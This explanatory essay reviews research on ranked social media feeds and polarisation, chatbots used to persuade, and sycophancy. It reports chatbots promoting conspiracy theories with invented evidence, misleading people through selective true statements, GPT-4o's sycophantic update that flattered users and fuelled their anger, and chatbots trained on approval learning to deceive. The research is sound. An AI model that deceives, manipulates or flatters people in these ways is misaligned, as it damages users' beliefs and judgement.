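Switching the ranked feed on had a statistically significant effect in every row except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect in any row. The issues in the second row included inflation, immigration and crime. About 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed.

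A small sample can't explain why switching the ranked feed off had no effect. That comparison involved 3,759 people, about three times as many as the 1,206 in the comparison for switching it on. If switching it off had reversed the combined effect of switching it on, opinions would have moved by −0.12 SD, and the experiment was precise enough to rule that out.

### Accounts that people kept following

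Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. X's ranked feed showed more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 SD more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. The researchers then checked what these people's chronological feeds would have contained, and found that the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

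The users who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so their chronological feed could still show them accounts they had first found through the ranking. If the same happens on Facebook, the chronological feed that Guess and colleagues tested removed the ranking but left many of its past effects in place.

The experiment showed that switching the algorithmic feed on changed both users' opinions and which accounts they followed, but it didn't establish that the new accounts changed their opinions. Opinions can also persist without reminders. The two groups of users differed before the experiment, since people had to choose the chronological feed deliberately. Those who had chosen it were slightly older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. The contrast between switching on and off remained after adjusting for such differences, but Gauthier and colleagues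 acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it.

If followed accounts are the reason, leaving a platform should have more effect than changing the feed, because it removes those accounts too. The evidence is mixed. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to stay off Facebook for a month. A broad index of political polarisation fell, but the measures of affective polarisation within it did not change significantly. In a larger experiment in 2020, affective polarisation fell slightly, but the change was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

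Switching on X's ranked feed mainly changed the opinions of Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. But if Republicans move to the right and Democrats stay where they are, the parties grow further apart, so X's ranking may have increased issue polarisation without making either side dislike the other more.

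### Why the results differ

The results from Facebook and X conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues found no political effect when people on Facebook switched from a ranked to a chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when people on X did the same. The political effect on X appeared when people switched from a chronological to a ranked feed, which the Meta experiments did not test.

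The outcomes also differ in how easily they change. People form their feelings about the two parties over many years, but far fewer will have had a settled view of a criminal investigation in the news that summer. An experiment that measures only party feelings could miss changes in opinions about current events. That can't explain the Meta results, though, because those studies also measured opinions on issues.

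The amount of political content probably matters too. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, about half of the posts on X were political, compared with 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues' participants viewed an average of about 158 posts a day. About 17 of these were hostile, and the extension removed about 15 of those. In Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment, people saw only 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of more than 250. The two teams used different definitions, but the large gap suggests that the Facebook experiment barely tested the effect of hostile posts.

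It is harder to explain why Piccardi and colleagues found an effect on affective polarisation while Gauthier and colleagues, also studying X, did not. Ordinary ranking may add too few hostile posts to have a noticeable effect. In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues found hostility towards the other side in 46% of political posts in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological one. Switching from ranked to chronological would remove about 17% of the hostile political posts, far less than the 91% that Piccardi and colleagues removed. If the effect is proportional to the share of hostile posts removed, warmth towards the other party would rise by only 0.4 degrees, probably too little for Gauthier and colleagues to detect.

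For people who switch the algorithm on, however, the same calculation gives an increase of 21% (from 38% to 46%), close to the 23% increase that lowered warmth by almost 2.5 degrees in the other half of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. An effect that large would probably have shown up in Gauthier and colleagues' data, but it didn't. The posts that the extension inserted may have been more provocative than those X normally adds, or the 2.5 degrees may be an overestimate. Piccardi and colleagues' results are good evidence that hostile posts can make people like the other party less, but they don't show that X's ordinary ranking does so.

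The length of the experiments doesn't explain why their results differ, since three months on Facebook produced no measurable change and a week on X did. But many people use a feed for years, longer than any of these experiments lasted. Detecting small effects also takes large samples, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a later test of redesigned rankings, recruited 9,386 people.

### When everyone uses ranked feeds

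*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses a power grid to illustrate why experiments on individuals can't measure social media's effect on a whole society. Suppose engineers want to know whether surges in demand cause blackouts, so they increase demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, and there is no blackout. If they increase demand at many substations, the whole grid fails, including the control group. In both cases the outcome is the same for the treated and control substations, so the engineers might wrongly conclude that surges don't matter. Users of a social platform are similarly connected, whichever feed they have.

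Bak-Coleman and colleagues also warn against assuming that removing something reverses its effects. If people who learned a language with Duolingo can still speak it after a week without the app, that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing. Gauthier and colleagues' results fit this pattern.

A steady effect could be too small to detect even if it disappeared as soon as people changed feeds. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that affective polarisation in the United States rose from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, an increase of around 1.1 SD, or 0.6 degrees a year. If ranked feeds had caused all of this growth, undoing three months of it would reduce polarisation by 0.15 degrees, or less than 0.01 SD. The smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could detect was two to three times larger.

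These arguments explain how experiments could miss a large effect, but they aren't evidence of one. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* also includes the caveat that social media may have created polarisation in the past even if changing feeds now does little to reduce it.

Studies can come closer to measuring the effect on a society by comparing places where people began using the internet or social media at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, these studies fairly consistently link social media to more polarisation, more hate crime and greater support for populists. But they measure the effect of everything that comes with access to the internet or a platform, so they can't show how much is due to ranking.

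### Simulated networks without ranking

In a simulation, researchers can change the feed for everyone at once. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a social network of 500 users. Each had a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey, and a language model decided what that user posted and reposted and whom they followed. The network soon divided along party lines, with about 92% of follows going to users on the same side. A few users attracted most of the followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers.

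The researchers conclude that a platform can develop these problems without a complex recommendation algorithm. But the basic version still used a simple form of ranking. Half of each user's feed came from accounts they followed, and the other half favoured popular posts from strangers. A version that showed strangers' posts in chronological order is a better test. In that version, the most popular user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203, but the network remained just as divided by party, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger.

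So ranking may concentrate attention on a few accounts, while people's choices about whom to follow divide them by party. The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed. A language model playing a Republican or a Democrat may also favour its party more than a real person would. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but all three could exaggerate partisanship in the same way.

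Researchers have only begun to check such simulations against human behaviour. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users reacted to posts from X. Adding news to their feeds made them engage with news more, as it had in a comparable study of real people. This result is encouraging, but clicks on news are easier to predict than whom people will follow over time or how their opinions will change.

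*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment with people in which a ranking that both rewarded engagement and adapted to the user increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. A ranking algorithm may therefore increase sorting by party, even if people also sort themselves without one.

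### Other causes of polarisation

Affective polarisation in the United States was growing long before Facebook opened in 2004. Boxell and colleagues studied 11 other countries and found that it rose in some and fell in others, although social media spread in all of them. If feeds were the main cause, the trends would probably be more similar across countries.

In an earlier study, the same researchers found that between 1996 and 2012, polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as older Americans. Cable news is another possible cause. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated that it could account for an increase in political polarisation about as large as the one between 2000 and 2008.

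This is strong evidence that polarisation can grow without ranked feeds, but weaker evidence about the effects of feeds in more recent years. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, four years after the data on older Americans end. Social media may also indirectly affect people who don't use it, for instance when television programmes discuss an argument that began on Twitter.

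## How far can a chatbot that is told to persuade change beliefs?

In the experiments on feeds, political opinions changed little even over weeks or months. A single conversation with a chatbot told to persuade can change them much more, at least for a while. Researchers have found that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories about as easily as out of them.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

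Most earlier attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories had little effect. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported better results in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a chatbot argued against those reasons over three rounds of messages. Average belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Belief hardly changed among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

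The method might fail just after a shocking event, when there are few facts to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within 11 days of each event, they recruited Americans who suspected a conspiracy (472 after the first event and 1,042 after the second). Some discussed their suspicions with a chatbot that tried to reduce them, some read a list of the known facts, and the rest chatted about something else.

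After both events, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points out of 100, compared with the unrelated chat. The list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on facts and logic than it did with older theories. More of its sentences urged patience, asked questions or recommended reliable sources. These conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because there wasn't a clear one yet.

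A chatbot with these instructions would have argued that there was no conspiracy even if there had been one. Advising patience is sound either way, but confidently rejecting a theory a few days after an event can be a mistake.

Evidence that the conversations made people less suspicious of later events is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a second gunman. Among participants who had talked to the debunking chatbot, the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people were about half those among the others. The Kirk conversations slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories in general (3.3 points, p = 0.044), but had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan.

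### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. Choosing uncertain people left similar room for belief to rise or fall, but the results may not apply to committed believers or firm sceptics.

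The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without its usual safeguards. The 1,092 participants started with an average belief of 55. The chatbot raised belief by 13.6 points when promoting the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when debunking it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance.

The averages don't show that large shifts were more common with debunking, which moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promotion. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it. The promoting chatbot was agreeing with something participants already half believed, and they rated its arguments as stronger and more informative. Their trust in AI also rose more.

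The researchers then told everyone in the promotion group that the chatbot might have lied to them, and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. This shows that someone who knows exactly which claims to rebut can correct a false belief straight away. It doesn't show how long the belief would have lasted without a correction. People misled in ordinary life also rarely get a correction so quickly.

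OpenAI's standard GPT-4o, tested on another 814 people, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and had much the same effect. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote a theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every row except the third.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
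| GPT-4o without safeguards | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Debunking lowered belief by 11 to 13 points with the three versions of GPT-4o, and by 17 to 25 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok.

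When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in most conversations and refused outright in another 16%. It complied in about a fifth, so its safeguards were strong but not complete. The other three developers' models had no comparable protection, although they were among the most advanced available at the time.

### Requiring the chatbot to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed its ability to debunk them. The researchers recruited these participants separately from those in the second experiment, so the comparison is not randomised. However, the debunking results were so similar in both experiments that a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain the large drop in promotion.

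The instruction worked partly because the chatbot didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the promotion conversations. In these conversations, it often argued against the theory once it began presenting accurate information, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as effective as the standard version.

The chatbot still raised belief, using mostly true claims. A chatbot can mention a suspicious coincidence and leave out the ordinary explanation, or place two true statements side by side so that they suggest a false conclusion. Across the first three experiments, even the promotion conversations with the most accurate claims increased belief. Checking claims one at a time would miss this kind of deception, which would count as manipulation if manipulation is understood as trickery.

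An accuracy instruction also protects people only if the chatbot's operator chooses to include it, and a propagandist would leave it out. GPT-5.2's resistance is more useful because it is part of the model, but a propagandist could use a different model.

### Private beliefs and public posts

In the fourth experiment, which used Claude, Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.2, 1,272 participants were also asked to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points, and increased the proportion who would share one opposing it by 22.2 points.

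Promotion had much less effect on sharing. The proportion who would share a supportive post rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 after conversations with Grok, both just short of statistical significance. The rise was smaller with Gemini. Yet all three models substantially increased private belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation.

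If that is right, chatbots that promote conspiracy theories may do less to spread them on social media than the changes in belief suggest. But for ethical reasons nobody posted anything, and all the participants started out unsure. People already convinced of a theory may worry less about being wrong in public.

### Changing voters' minds

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in December 2025. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Nature*) reported experiments before elections in three countries. Participants talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates, and rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

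Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, which includes an interview with Gabriela Czarnek, reports on a study of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. The effect was roughly four times that of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

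The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland, where voters discussed the main candidates in the 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the chatbots often moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more. They also moved opinion in Massachusetts by double digits on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans had heard about Trump for years and probably had firmer opinions about him than about psychedelics, which may explain much of the difference.

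In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the American chatbots persuaded more when discussing policies than when discussing a candidate's personality, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. Much of the effect seems to have come from the facts the chatbots cited. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

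The chatbots had been told to stick to the truth, and their claims were mostly accurate. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. Czarnek suggests that the models reproduce a pattern in what people share, since earlier research found that right-leaning Americans share more misleading content.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), tested which features make a chatbot persuasive. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

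| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the chatbot information about the person | 0.4 |

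The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This resembles the training on approval that taught a chatbot to deceive simulated users, except that it scored replies on predicted persuasion. The method made a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need access to the largest models.

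Personal information had only a small effect, which may surprise people who worry about chatbots tailoring propaganda to each voter. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the first row of the table. Hackenburg and colleagues had an unusually large sample, so their estimate of that advantage deserves more weight. Even a generic conversation is partly tailored, because the chatbot responds to what the person says.

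### The trade-off with accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appealing to the user's moral values. Focusing on facts and evidence worked best. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

These claims only had to look like facts, and 81% of them were accurate overall. The most persuasive settings tended to produce the least accurate claims. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the chatbot was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. For a chatbot combining all the most persuasive features, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate.

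Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of chatbots making so many claims, not the reason they persuade. Rand, who worked on both of the December studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones added to the effect. They also told one model to make things up, and it didn't become more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments also suggest this, since Claude raised belief at least as much as Gemini and Grok while inventing far less.

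### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, with skilled human persuaders. These included professional canvassers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

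| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the first two studies | 13.9 |

During the coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

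Speed explains much of the AI's advantage. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of a human reply, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. People were also poor at noticing inaccurate claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

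Another experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased donations by an average of 21p and the fundraisers by 7p. The conversations were in text, which suits a chatbot better than it suits fundraisers, who may be more persuasive on a doorstep, where they can use their voice and manner. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than setting up a monthly payment.

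### Suggestions that shift the writer's opinion

A chatbot can persuade people without debating them. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, a team from Cornell University and elsewhere tested writing assistants that suggest text as people type. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether schools should use standardised tests and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. Some received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had secretly biased towards one side. Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective* reports that the study had 2,582 participants in total.

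Afterwards, people who had used the assistant held opinions closer to the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the assistant had more influence than similar suggestions shown as ordinary text. Reading the arguments therefore can't explain the whole effect.

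Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence on them. Warning them about the bias, either before or after they used the assistant, didn't reduce the effect. A label saying that an assistant may be biased is therefore unlikely to protect people. The label doesn't tell them which suggestions are slanted or what a balanced set would have contained, and their attention is on their essay.

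Suspicion can make a chatbot less persuasive when it argues openly. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. Being told that a chatbot favours the other party may put people on their guard when a general warning about bias does not.

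### Disagreeing without increasing hostility

Persuasion can also moderate extreme views. In Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, 1,035 Americans first gave their views on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and the war in Ukraine. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's point of view, softened its own claims and asked questions. A control group talked to a chatbot about firefighters.

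The researchers measured how far each person's answer was from the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle when people answer again, so the comparison with the control group is essential. The blunt chatbot made views 0.28 SD less extreme than in the control group and the receptive chatbot made them 0.27 SD less extreme, with no detectable difference between the two styles of argument.

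Whether the chatbot was receptive or blunt did affect how participants felt about people who disagreed with them. On a feeling thermometer, participants who had talked to the receptive chatbot felt 0.23 SD warmer towards such people than the control group, and 0.55 SD warmer than those who had talked to the blunt one. The receptive chatbot also made people more willing to talk to someone who disagreed with them. The blunt one moderated opinions but seems to have increased hostility, so a chatbot can reduce issue polarisation while making affective polarisation worse.

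Hruschka and Appel took all their measurements straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the warmth lasted. Moving people towards the middle also isn't always an improvement. They chose issues on which they considered compromise reasonable, and they warn against using such chatbots to soften opposition to racist or anti-democratic views.

### Outside a paid survey

The persuasive effects of these conversations fade at different rates, as the table shows.

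| Topic | Time since the conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories (2024) | 2 months | All of it |
| American presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| British political issues, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42% |
| British political issues, newer models | 5–10 months | About a seventh |

In the last row, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Changes in political opinion may fade faster than changes in conspiracy beliefs because people keep hearing political arguments from both sides. Someone who has learned why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may not come across a new defence of it. No experiment has directly compared how long the two kinds of change last.

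Even these reduced effects may overstate what would happen outside a survey, because the researchers paid people to take part. In the 2025 British experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes. That suggests many found the conversation interesting. But they had already set aside time for a study, whereas a voter who gets a campaign's text message can ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently from those who do.

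Reach can matter more than persuasiveness. If a chatbot moves people by 3 points but only 5% of voters talk to it, it changes average opinion by 0.15 points. An advertisement that moves people by 0.75 points and is seen by 60% of voters changes average opinion by 0.45 points, even though the chatbot has four times the effect on each person it reaches. Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many votes this has changed.

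Rival messages also reduce the effect. In most of these experiments, people heard only one side, but in an election both parties could use equally persuasive chatbots. The conspiracy experiments offer some evidence about competing chatbots, because a second chatbot corrected the first. The second had the stronger effect, but it had the advantages of coming last, having the facts on its side and being able to reveal that the first had been told to mislead. Nobody has shown what happens when two chatbots argue opposite sides of a tax policy over several weeks.

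Repeated use could have a larger effect than the experiments measured. Each experiment covered only one or a few conversations, but many people consult the same chatbot every day, and frequent small influences might build up or at least keep an effect from fading. A writing assistant also has an advantage over a campaign chatbot, because people use it for their own purposes and don't have to agree to a political discussion.

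The newest models in these experiments were available by May 2026. Developers have since released stronger ones, but no published experiment seems to have measured how persuasive they are. They may not be much more persuasive if persuasion depends mainly on supplying many relevant claims quickly, which earlier models could already do. Newer models could still differ a great deal in how accurate their claims are and in whether they refuse to mislead people, as GPT-5.2 usually did.

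## What do chatbots do to beliefs when nobody tells them to persuade?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers gave each chatbot a side to argue for. Chatbots rarely get such an instruction in everyday conversations, but they can still change what people believe, mainly by agreeing with them. This sycophancy strengthens whatever view each user brings to the conversation, so unlike propaganda, it doesn't push everyone in the same direction.

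### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Even a slight preference among raters for answers that agree with them can affect a chatbot. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer that contradicts them with an inaccurate one that agrees with them. In 30% of cases, they know enough to spot the error and choose the accurate answer. In the other 70%, they choose the agreeable answer three times out of four. The agreeable answer then wins 52.5% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. Reinforcement learning can then turn this small difference in scores into a strong tendency to agree.

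In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because of this problem. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

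The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats also made the sycophancy worse.

Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no routine test for sycophancy. It went ahead because users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. That test relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to revealing that those ratings were misleading. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

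OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test of each change alone, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But the idea that the ratings contributed is consistent with the simulations in which a chatbot trained on users' approval learned to deceive them.

### How flattery affects users' judgement

Chatbots remained sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from several developers and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

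The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the differences, on scales from 1 to 7, between participants who received endorsement and those who received criticism.

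| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Felt that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. These effects did not depend on whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

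Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better and trusted their source more. They also rated their likelihood of returning for advice 13% higher. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The differences between the two groups therefore combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and don't show how either group would have felt without advice. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been in the wrong, so some of the flattery may have been deserved.

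*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots, most of them about political topics such as gun control or abortion. The researchers told some chatbots to validate the person's views and others to challenge them, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Views became more extreme and more certain after a validating conversation, and less so after a challenging one. People preferred the validating chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased.

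In the third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason people's views became more extreme, and validation was the main reason they enjoyed the conversation. Removing validation from a chatbot's replies might therefore make it less pleasant without making it much less influential.

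Some conversations with chatbots leave people better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British experiment in which people who researched political topics with a chatbot came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones, to the same extent as people who searched the internet. Someone looking up a fact probably expresses fewer opinions for a chatbot to agree with than someone describing a quarrel.

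### How a rational user can become certain of something false

Vanity and careless thinking may explain some of these effects, but sycophancy can also mislead a user who has neither fault. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial.

The user starts 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous, although they are safe. In each round, the user says either that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, with a probability equal to their current confidence in that opinion. The chatbot looks at two news items and tells the user about one of them. If vaccines are safe, each item has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming, and if they are dangerous, these chances are reversed.

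The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a belief by how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true. An alarming item is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5 divided by 2/5), so it multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 1.5. A reassuring item divides the odds by 1.5. All that matters is how many more alarming items than reassuring ones the user has heard:

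odds that vaccines are dangerous = 1.5^(alarming items − reassuring items)

| Net alarming items | Odds | Confidence that vaccines are dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 11 | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99.2% |

After twelve net confirmations, the user is more than 99% certain of the belief. Chandra and colleagues call this catastrophic because someone that certain might act on it, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

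With an impartial chatbot, which picks one of the two items at random, this almost never happens. Only 40% of the items it mentions are alarming, and the chance that they will ever outnumber the reassuring ones by twelve is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%. A completely sycophantic chatbot that is willing to make things up instead confirms whatever opinion the user has just voiced. The first opinion is a matter of chance, but the confirmation makes the user more likely to voice it again. In simulations of 100 rounds, about half of these users became almost certain that vaccines are dangerous.

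A chatbot that was sycophantic in only one reply in ten was already more likely to mislead users than an impartial one. A chatbot that made up claims at random also misled some users, but fewer, because its errors didn't follow their opinions.

The speed of the process depends on numbers the researchers chose for illustration. If each confirmation multiplied the odds by only 1.1, the user would need 49 net confirmations to pass 99%. Real people may also realise that a chatbot's tenth argument repeats its second, while the simulated user counts every reply as new evidence.

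### Misleading people with true statements

Preventing the chatbot from making things up reduces the risk in the model but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose which true items to mention. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can mention an alarming item whenever at least one of the two items is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. If the user says vaccines are safe, it will mention an alarming item only when both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time.

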